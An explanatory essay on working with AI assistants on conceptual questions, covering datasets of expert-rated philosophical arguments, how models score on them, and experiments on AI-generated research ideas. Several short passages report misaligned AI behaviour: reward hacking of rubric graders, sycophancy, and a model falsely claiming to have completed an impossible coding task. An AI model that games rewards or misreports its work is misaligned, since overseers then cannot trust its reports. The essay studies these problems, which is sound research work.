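# Working with AI assistants on open conceptual questions

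## What conceptual questions are and which parts of the work an AI can take on

A conceptual question is one that people can make progress on by weighing arguments, even though nobody has access to the correct answer and there is no agreed method for finding it. Most of philosophy consists of such questions, as do large parts of decision theory (the study of what it is rational to choose) and the theoretical side of AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend). Researchers in these fields can now work with AI assistants, which are large language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) that people use in conversation or equip with tools such as web search. An agent is an assistant that carries out many steps on its own before reporting back. Current assistants answer questions about free will as fluently as questions about long division, but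 users can find out whether the answer is right only for long division.

### Two properties

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) offer this as a rough definition in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for which they collected philosophical arguments and had experts rate them. The question "Is utilitarianism right?" has both properties. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. No experiment or proof would settle whether that is so, but philosophers have learned a good deal from objections and replies about what accepting it would commit them to.

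An open question can still be checkable, meaning that people can test proposed answers by proof, calculation, code or experiment. For example, nobody knows whether there is a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Such an algorithm would split any whole number into primes in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length in digits. Mathematicians agree that the question would be settled by either a procedure with a proof that it is fast enough or a proof that no such procedure exists. A known correct answer used to score proposed answers is usually called ground truth.

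Real projects mix the two kinds of question, and Cooper and colleagues give voting theory as an example. Suppose someone wants to recommend a voting method. A proof can settle whether a given list of formal requirements contradicts itself. But which requirements a voting rule ought to meet is a conceptual question, and so is whether some formal condition on ballots captures what people mean by fairness. Even with a flawless proof, the recommendation can still depend on the choice of requirements. Anyone who gives such a project to an assistant is asking both kinds of question, often in the same sentence.

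The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), based on how people evaluate the work. In some fields they use a single number, as when engineers try to lower a language model's prediction error. Ordinary empirical science relies on experiments and formal methods, and its experts have a fairly strong record of coming to agree. In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and never get to see the answer. Carlsmith puts philosophy, futurism and conceptual alignment research in this category. Conceptual alignment research uses argument and theory to study how AI systems could come to do what people intend, for example by criticising a safety proposal that nobody can test yet. He counts work as conceptual only to the extent that no test exists by the time somebody has to judge it. Experiments now bear on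 some ideas about deceptive AI that used to be pure theory.

In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that conceptual progress matters more in normal science than this division implies. The reader had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and had found very different numbers. Working out whether those numbers measure the same thing is presumably conceptual work. The objection seems right. As in the voting case, the label "conceptual" suits single questions better than whole fields.

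### Rating arguments when nobody can rate conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument about it is any good. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Alice, who defends utilitarianism. Bob might object that it clashes with common moral judgements about the trolley problem, in which killing one person can save several, or that it runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader can find both objections sensible without having a settled view of utilitarianism, and can also see that the infinity objection loses nearly all its force if Alice restricted her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that rating arguments this way is hard to justify theoretically. Their empirical evidence is that few large philosophical debates have ever ended, while both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and that textbooks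 mostly teach arguments. They also acknowledge that when a position rests entirely on one contested intuition, rating a critique of it comes close to ruling on the question itself.

In their useful vocabulary, a position is a stated view with its argument, and a critique is an objection to it. Centrality is how important the point under attack is to the position, and strength is how successfully the critique attacks that point. One position in their collection is in favor of approval voting, in which voters tick as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets people vote honestly without strategy. The critique gives the example of a voter who likes A slightly more than B and detests C. She would naturally tick A and B. But if C has no chance and B might beat A, she does better to tick only A, so she has to think strategically after all. Four raters all found this critique clear, but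 their ratings of it varied a fair amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, they put its centrality between 0.33 and 0.50 and its strength between 0.55 and 0.94.

### The parts of the work

An assistant can attempt every activity involved in conceptual research. The table uses a project on approval voting to show what the assistant produces and what a person can do with it.

| Part of the work | What an assistant returns | How a person can check it |
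|---|---|---|
| Finding literature | A reading list on strategic voting, with summaries | Open each source and compare it with the summary; search separately for what the list omits |
| Formulating the question | Several readings of "does approval voting reward honesty?" | Ask what would count as an answer to each reading, and whether the original worry survives |
| Proposing positions | A view with an argument for it | Write out the premises; see whether the conclusion follows and which premise an opponent would reject |
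| Finding objections and counterexamples | A critique, or a case that a definition gets wrong | Work through the case by hand; rate centrality and strength against the position as written |
| Formalising | Definitions, axioms, perhaps a proof | Check the proof line by line or with software; try the definitions on familiar cases |
| Judging which considerations matter | A ranking or an overall verdict | Compare it with a ranking made beforehand and with other experts; no direct test exists |
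| Writing | A draft | Trace each claim back to the notes; strike what the author would not defend |

Any estimate of the time an assistant saves should account for the time a person needs to do the checking in the right-hand column. That time varies a great deal from row to row.

*From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026) reviews 151 papers on language models in research and finds that the models speed up literature synthesis and drafting, but also give inaccurate references and cite studies that do not exist. A one-sided summary of a real debate is harder to notice than an invented reference. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and agents work together in science, distinguishes the stage of a project from how settled its standards are. Routine retrieval of papers mainly requires good coverage, while assessing conflicting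 papers requires comparing their evidence and keeping the disagreement visible. The survey lists shallow fluency and a bias towards majority opinion among the risks for such contested judgements. This bias matters to philosophers, who may be reading the literature for the minority view.

Much of the work of checking a position is finding what it assumes. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a tool that shows users the decisions behind an AI's answer and where different decisions would have led. One participant in its user study said that their questioning without the tool had been "pretty generic". This is only one remark, but it points to a real difficulty, since users can't dispute a choice behind an answer until they know where it was made.

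Counterexamples can be hard to check, even though each is a small, self-contained case. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model attack a definition and another repair it, repeatedly, for 20 concepts. Human experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid, and a model acting as judge accepted roughly twice as many as the humans did. Asking a second AI is therefore a poor substitute for working through the case. When an idea is formalised, software can verify that a theorem follows from the axioms, but whether the axioms fit the idea remains a conceptual question.

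Judgments about which considerations matter are the hardest to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies two such tasks in alignment research: deciding how relevant a result is to the thing one cares about, and combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Ten papers that all presuppose the same theory of how models behave give much less support than ten independent reasons would. Similarly, in philosophy, five objections to approval voting that all depend on the same view of what makes a ballot honest are worth little more than one, and an assistant can produce all five in seconds.

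### Training with and without checkable answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run the model over an immense body of text and keep adjusting the weights so that the words that actually come next become more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The text presumably contains good and bad philosophy, as Cooper and colleagues note, and pre-training makes the model better at predicting both.

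Post-training then shapes the model for use, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. Where answers are checkable, this can run automatically. In one common version the model produces a group of attempts at a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward *R*, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

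score of attempt *i* = *Rᵢ* − average of all *R* in the group

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Updating the weights then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to read the solutions, and the procedure can run on vast numbers of problems. Developers have used it to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

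Training depends on the reward *R*, which a program can supply for "what are the prime factors of 91?" but not for "is approval voting fair?" *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, named the lack of a reliable reward for some tasks as an open problem, since longer training gives the model more opportunity to exploit the flaws of an unreliable one.

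One substitute for crisp criteria is human approval, which works for some tasks because people can judge the results without them. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, and most readers can tell clear prose from muddled prose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research judgement is often different because people make systematic errors when assessing it. Training on approval then leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. A related danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy.

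Developers can also have a second model grade answers against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The results then depend strongly on the quality of the grader, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence on medical and science questions. They took the criteria for which an answer had newly earned credit during training and asked three stronger models whether the credit was deserved. On the medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even with strong grading, judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the model as it was before training. Completeness had improved, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. The judges were also AI models,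 so their verdicts aren't ground truth, but they give a user some reason not to be impressed by an answer merely because it covers every heading.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start from the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. They had a small model write several stories, compare them in pairs and pick the best. A stronger model rated these picks higher on average than single attempts. They then trained the model with such comparisons as the reward, adding new criteria as training went on. Human readers preferred the trained model's fiction to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and its answers to health questions improved too. Motwani and colleagues did not test philosophy, where it is less clear that judging is easier, since the model judge in Drucker and Mahowald's study accepted many bad counterexamples.

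It is also possible that skill learned on checkable problems carries over to conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues guess that the "thinking" of reasoning models mostly does not, since it made little difference to how well models rated arguments, although generally stronger models rated them better. Bowkis and colleagues consider the question unresolved and note that transfer is hard to measure on a task where performance can't be scored. Assistants will probably be most dependable in the rows of the table with a firm check, such as proofs, and least dependable in the overall weighing of considerations. This prediction is based on how developers train models, and tests may show it to be wrong.

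Liang and colleagues describe AI systems of late 2026 that retrieve and synthesise literature, generate hypotheses, run analyses, revise manuscripts and simulate peer review. In 2025, leading models had already solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such abilities "jagged" because the same systems fail at some basic tasks, but its evidence ends in December 2025, so the failings it lists are those known at that date. More recent models still misreport their work at times. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from 2026, which show that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. In philosophy, Carlsmith found the models of spring 2025 better than most smart undergraduates and helpful as thought partners, though this is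 one experienced user's impression.

### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence on how much AI assistants help with conceptual work comes in five kinds. Tests of models give many systems the same tasks and score the results, which makes the systems easy to compare. But without ground truth, the score measures agreement with human raters, and a model may have seen the test questions in training. Experiments with people compare those who work with AI and those who work without it. Some study the users more than the output, looking at deference (accepting a conclusion because the AI gives it, without assessing the reasons) or homogenisation (the narrowing of ideas across many people who use similar models). Random assignment lets these experiments show cause and effect, but they need an outcome that can be measured soon, so they favour short tasks over work that takes months, as a philosophical paper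 can.

Surveys reach many working researchers, but they record researchers' beliefs about their own speed and quality, which may be wrong. Case reports describe real research in detail, but people tend to write up successes, and nobody knows what the same person would have managed alone. Theoretical argument can address situations that nobody has observed yet, such as reliance on systems more capable than their users. However, it is only as good as its premises, and it is itself conceptual work. The warnings by Carlsmith and by Bowkis and colleagues about research that people cannot check are mostly research of that sort themselves.

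## Tests of how well AI models judge and write philosophy

Nobody has an answer key for conceptual questions, so tests of AI models in philosophy rely on human judgment. Some researchers test whether a model rates arguments the way experts do. Others ask experts to evaluate philosophy written by a model. Cooper and colleagues' dataset tests how well models judge arguments, and its results depend a good deal on how they chose the arguments and who rated them.

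### The dataset and its rubric

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 expert ratings. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. The team adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and took 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The team made some of these deliberately hard by generating a large number of critiques, having its best model judges rate them all, and picking from those on which the judges disagreed most.

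Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings, and five other people supplied between 25 and 211 each. Rating a short position and its critique took 5 to 15 minutes. Except in some early cases, raters were not shown where a critique came from, but they could often tell from the style that a model had written it.

The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1. Besides centrality and strength, raters judge a critique's correctness (how much of what it claims is true), clarity (how well a careful reader can work out exactly what it means), dead weight (how much of it contributes nothing to the argument), focus on a single issue, and overall quality. A critique can be entirely correct and still worthless, for instance if it addresses something the position doesn't depend on. Appeals to authority get a strength of 0, such as the remark that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is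 not physical, when made against a defence of dualism.

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings in terms of degrees of belief. Suppose that, on some position, X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and either would be enough for Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique attacks only X. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%, so the centrality is about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as credible as before, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two, 1/6, measures how far the critique refutes the whole position, since the probability of Z also falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

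Cooper and colleagues score models only on this product of centrality and strength because raters who agree about the total damage often divide it differently between the two. Suppose a critique shows that a voting method violates a requirement that turns out not to matter much. One rater may think the critique attacks the claim that the method meets all important requirements. That claim is central but the critique barely weakens it, so the rater gives a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another may think the critique attacks the claim that the method meets this particular requirement, and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The product is 0.1 either way. The overall score starts from the product, which the rater then adjusts for insight, precision, errors and padding.

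### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that no set of purely descriptive premises can establish a moral conclusion. The position offers this argument as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

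The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. According to the position, both premises are descriptive, since the first is about what somebody believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This fails because premise 1 only reports a belief, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to an obligation. A person who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three experts gave the critique full marks for centrality, because it would refute the position if it were right, but rated its strength 0, 0 and 0.10 and its overall quality 0, 0 and 0.05.

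Another critique targets premise 2. For the argument to work, "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" has to cover her moral beliefs. It then implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, though the sentence looks like a description of her track record. Given premise 1, the person who denies all obligations can't accept it. The same three experts gave this critique a strength of 1 and overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

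Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave the failed critique a strength of 0.9, a correctness of 1 and an overall score of 0.9. It drew the relevant distinction in its written reasoning, stating that premise 1 describes a belief and that only the content of the belief is an ought-statement. It then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim through that content, and called this a well-known fallacy. It did not check whether accepting the premise commits anyone to the content. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. They found that techniques such as putting worked examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors, but not all.

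The mistake would be easy to miss in ordinary use because the objection resembles a famous, respectable one and the model praised it in specific, well-organised terms. A reader who had proposed the objection would have had little reason to recheck it.

### Turning ratings into scores

The main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques of the same position, and suppose the expert gave them overall scores of *a* and *b*, with *a* higher. The model's loss on the pair is

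- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher,
- *a* − *b* if it rates the second one higher,
- (*a* − *b*)/2 if it rates them equal.

A wrong order gives a loss of almost 1 for the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, but would give a loss of only 0.02 if the expert scores were 0.45 and 0.43. The losses are averaged over the pairs for each position and then over all positions. A lower average is better.

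This measure ignores absolute scores, so a model that gives every critique a high mark but gets the order right loses nothing. If Claude Opus 4 had given the good Aunt Dahlia critique 0.95, its 0.9 for the bad one would have cost nothing at all. Cooper and colleagues therefore use another measure as well, which compares the ratings directly:

loss = 0.5 × (difference in overall score) + 0.2 × (difference in strength × centrality) + 0.1 × (difference in correctness) + 0.1 × (difference in clarity) + 0.05 × (difference in dead weight) + 0.05 × (difference in single issue)

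The formula uses the absolute value of each difference. When the expert finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count. The formula gives 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73 when applied to Claude Opus 4's verdict on the failed critique and Emery Cooper's ratings. The model's average over the dataset was 0.242, so this was one of its worst mistakes.

### How the models did

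The ranking error covers 856 pairs of critiques on 255 positions. Both measures below use Emery Cooper's ratings as the standard. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Ranking error | Loss on all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 ± 0.016 | 0.211 ± 0.009 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 ± 0.018 | 0.234 ± 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.222 ± 0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 ± 0.016 | 0.279 ± 0.012 |
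| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 ± 0.017 | 0.319 ± 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 ± 0.018 | 0.375 ± 0.016 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 ± 0.019 | 0.338 ± 0.015 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 ± 0.024 | 0.365 ± 0.015 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 ± 0.024 | 0.360 ± 0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 ± 0.023 | 0.433 ± 0.016 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 ± 0.016 | – |

Random ratings put about half the pairs in the wrong order. GPT-5's error was a little under half as large, so it got roughly a quarter of the pairs wrong, with pairs that have a large gap between them counting for more. The smallest models did no better than chance. Within each company, newer and larger models mostly did better. Cooper and colleagues had worried that sycophancy, or safety training that discourages a model from questioning accepted ideas, might make stronger models worse judges. The ranking shows no sign of this, although such training could still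 be holding all the models back.

Gemini 2.5 Flash does much better on the first measure than on the second, probably because it ranked the critiques reasonably well but gave them the wrong scores. The experts' average overall score was only a little above 0.3, so a model that rates most critiques as decent will do badly on the second measure even if it ranks them well.

The finding that "thinking" helps little comes from ten pairs in which the same or a closely related model ran with and without it. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. These differences are small relative to the confidence intervals. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step before answering, so the comparison tests only what trained, extended thinking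 adds to that. The two best models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, are reasoning models for which the paper has no matching pair, so their training may have helped.

The scores may be too high or too low. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the authors themselves are nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. Emery Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges, which may have moved the standard slightly towards them. On the other hand, deliberately choosing critiques that divided the best model judges makes the test harder for those models. All the models date from 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the gap between GPT-5 and the experts is not evidence of a gap today.

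### How far the experts agreed

The experts agreed with each other more than the best model, GPT-5, agreed with them, but not by a wide margin. The ranking of models would mean little if experts disagreed with each other as much as with the models. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 critiques. Measured by the loss on all ratings, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with her, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5.

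Cooper and colleagues then studied how discussion affects disagreement. Four people rated 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two others rated part of the set. They rated without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were asked to change a rating only for reasons to do with the arguments, not merely because others disagreed. The raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average before the discussion, and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169. On the smaller set that all six people rated, however, the expert who was initially furthest from the final average (0.149) did about as badly as GPT-5 (0.153).

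Emery Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, with access to the best model judges' verdicts. Her average distance from the final result fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Her impression was that most of the improvement came from checking again and relatively little from the models' verdicts. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people could credit an assistant with an improvement that a second look would have produced anyway.

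Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs, and the raters could resolve nearly all of them. In one case they came to agree closely on the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This is good evidence for the dataset's premise that people can rate arguments without settling the question.

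Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique rests on a comparison between somebody born without legs and somebody whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The four overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison. Another disagreement concerned a proposal to enforce ethnic mixing in every district, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Anybody proposing forced relocation has presumably considered that objection, and raters differed over how much credit the critique still deserves. Their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. In cases like these,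 a model's apparent error may only reflect a difference in intuition.

The raters were also a small group, and several had designed the test, so their agreement might partly reflect shared habits of thought. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

### Arguments that look analytical

Newer work suggests how an AI judge can go wrong without misunderstanding any single argument. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the quality of reasoning in 3,563 peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Like critiques, peer reviews attack a stated view, but here the judge saw only the review and not the paper. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviews by an AI agent averaged 3.50 and reviews by people 2.86. Differences in length and conference accounted for about three quarters of the gap. The rubric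 had nine criteria, such as whether a criticism cites specific evidence and whether anyone could refute it, but their scores rose and fell together because the judge was mostly rating how analytical the review looked.

That may still be useful. For each of 35 papers, Chen and colleagues had a model write two reviews of about equal length, one built around a real, refutable concern and the other around minor requests. The review with the real concern scored higher in 33 cases. But models from the same family wrote and rated the reviews, and a concern can be refutable without being correct, like the clear and specific objection from Aunt Dahlia's first critic.

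The same study found that different versions of a model can label the same reviews quite differently. When asked to label the same review twice, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the same label 84% of the time. With four possible labels, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed only 33% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's score on Cooper and colleagues' dataset is therefore weak evidence of how its successor would score, and a researcher who gets a favourable verdict on an argument may not get one from the next version.

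High scores on a list of criteria raise a similar problem in ethics. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives scores out of 100 to proposals for resolving moral dilemmas, using criteria from three moral traditions: deontology (duty-based ethics), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The average was 74.5 for humans, 83.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 84.4 for Qwen 3.5 and 89.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored above the humans on every criterion, including practical wisdom (79.4 against 58.8). A proposal that satisfies all three traditions may well be a good way out of a dilemma, but philosophers mostly argue about cases in which the traditions conflict, and a high average doesn't help anyone decide which tradition to follow in those cases.

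### Experts reading philosophy by AI

Afroogh and colleagues mention an early test of AI-written philosophy, in which experts tried to tell answers by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The test is now mainly of historical interest. Even a perfect imitation would only have shown that the model could reproduce Dennett's manner and favourite ideas. Readers can mistake a bad argument for Dennett's if it sounds like him, and they might realise that the model wrote a good argument because it is new.

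Later researchers asked about quality instead. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The participants assessed philosophical responses without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, rated their own familiarity with generative AI, and gave interviews about its place in philosophical discussion. In the interviews, they moved from resistance, through acceptance of AI as a tool, to a principled criticism of it, even as they gave it more credit for formal competence. They also drew a sharper line around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking, which in their view needs understanding, a body and responsibility for what one says. In the blind assessments, however, they credited AI responses with kinds of originality that people usually associate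 with human philosophers.

One reading is that the participants had a fixed belief that AI can't do philosophy, and chose a new standard whenever it met the old one. Meng and colleagues' phrase for the mismatch, a failure of expectation calibration, fits this reading. They also offer a kinder one, in which encountering AI writing led the participants to work out what they had valued in philosophy all along. Someone who has only read fluent text written by a thinker may never have needed to separate the text from the thinker. Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both readings.

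The blind ratings count against the claim that AI responses lack originality, since participants found originality in them when they didn't know the source. But the ratings can't count against the claim that philosophy requires responsibility, because readers can't tell from an anonymous text whether anybody will stand by it. A fairer test of these standards would have philosophers write down in advance what they expect AI texts to lack, then check unlabelled texts for it. If they reliably found it missing from the AI texts, they would have learned something about the texts. The existing study can't decide the matter, because it had only 16 participants and the models changed over the three years.

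Blind assessment also removes information that some philosophers think a reader should use. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a human expert's authorship of a text is evidence that its view is worth thinking about, and would be even if a language model had produced the same words. This is plausible for a reader who is deciding what to read or can't follow every step. It is less convincing for a rater who has spent an hour on the argument and has already got most of the evidence from the text itself.

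In a larger trial now under way, *AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) invited people to submit up to three essays each on any philosophical topic. AI must have produced most of each essay, though some human guidance is allowed, and entrants must explain their method in a report. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and ten other philosophers. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with a further $5,000 for creative methods. Entries were due by 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

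The winning essays should give a better idea than any benchmark of what AI can write when somebody is trying hard, but they won't show what a typical user gets. An entrant may have generated hundreds of essays and submitted the best three, so the results may partly reflect the entrant's taste. All the entries are AI-written, so the contest doesn't compare them with human papers. The method reports may be more informative than the ranking. One commenter on the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly patch weaknesses that AI companies will soon remove, and hoped instead for methods that would still make a difference in five years.

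In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) cites the contest and a September 2026 study of AI's philosophical skills as part of a growing interest in AI work dedicated to philosophy. He works in both fields and is optimistic about combining them, which makes his criticisms of the present situation more credible. He writes that journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality and that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He knows of no well-documented case in which an AI system has solved a philosophical problem. Philosophers rarely agree that a human has solved one, so it is unclear what such a case would look like outside the more formal areas.

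### From single critiques to conclusions

People who ask an assistant a philosophical question usually want to know what to believe, and a test of single critiques measures only part of the skill needed to help them. Cooper and colleagues assume that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on conclusions, on the grounds that people do reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that a judge who is good at evaluating single critiques will be good at working out what to believe.

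Ratings of individual critiques don't determine their joint effect. Suppose five critiques of a position are each rated 0.3, meaning that each alone should lower a fully convinced reader's confidence to 70%. If the critiques are independent, all five together should lower it to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they all make the same point in different words, it should stay at 70%. A model could therefore match the experts' ratings of all five critiques and still badly misjudge how much confidence the position deserves.

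Small errors can also add up if they are in the same direction. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many arguments, but a model that slightly overrates every critique of an unpopular view could be far off in its conclusion, even though each error is small enough to look like ordinary disagreement. An average loss doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

The ranking error is also limited because it only compares critiques of the same position. To choose between two theories, someone has to find the best objection to each and decide which objection is more serious. The test supplied the critiques, so a model could do very well on it and still overlook the consideration that matters most.

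Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave a variety of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks professional philosophers about their views. Such a survey can show which positions the models favour, but not whether they favour them for good reasons. Agreement with most philosophers is also a poor measure of quality, because the majority may be wrong.

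Strohmaier hopes that scale will help, since AI systems could consider thousands of possible moves in a debate and try different ways of combining the judgements in the literature to see which positions remain well supported. But how to combine those judgements is itself a conceptual question, and different choices may favour different positions.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) presents Pensatura, a system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to make the step from arguments to conclusions explicit. It has a working prototype for philosophical questions about AI research. The system breaks an inquiry into tasks, records each argument's premises together with a claim about how they support the conclusion, and allows objections to both the premises and that claim. Such a record would at least let a reader see when five objections depend on the same premise.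 The prototype uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and includes tools for assigning probabilities. Lean can confirm that the Aunt Dahlia argument is valid, but its validity was not in dispute. Someone still has to judge how much credence to give premise 2 and whether it is implicitly a moral claim.

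## Experiments on the quality of ideas and documents produced with AI

A model that judges arguments less well than an expert could still improve the expert's work, for instance by suggesting an objection the expert would have missed. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare what people produce with AI to a baseline. The choice of baseline matters because people with AI may do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

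### Research ideas on paper

The best-known experiments on research ideas compare AI-generated ideas with experts' ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to each write one project proposal. Proposals had to be about new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them more accurate or less biased. The researchers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals.

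An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200 per topic, which the agent ranked by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from people.

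On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' averaged 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The two sets of ideas scored similarly on feasibility (6.34 for the AI, 6.61 for the experts) and overall quality (4.85 and 4.68).

In a third group, one of the researchers picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand. This group is the most like ordinary work with an assistant, where a person chooses among an AI's suggestions. It had the highest overall score, 5.34. Its lead over the experts' own ideas was statistically significant when every review counted separately, but not when the reviews of each idea were averaged first. The result may also reflect the taste of the one person who did all the choosing.

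The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought up their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also had trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

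### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned proposal; 19 of the proposals came from experts and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table compares the average scores of the same ideas before and after they were carried out.

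| Score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

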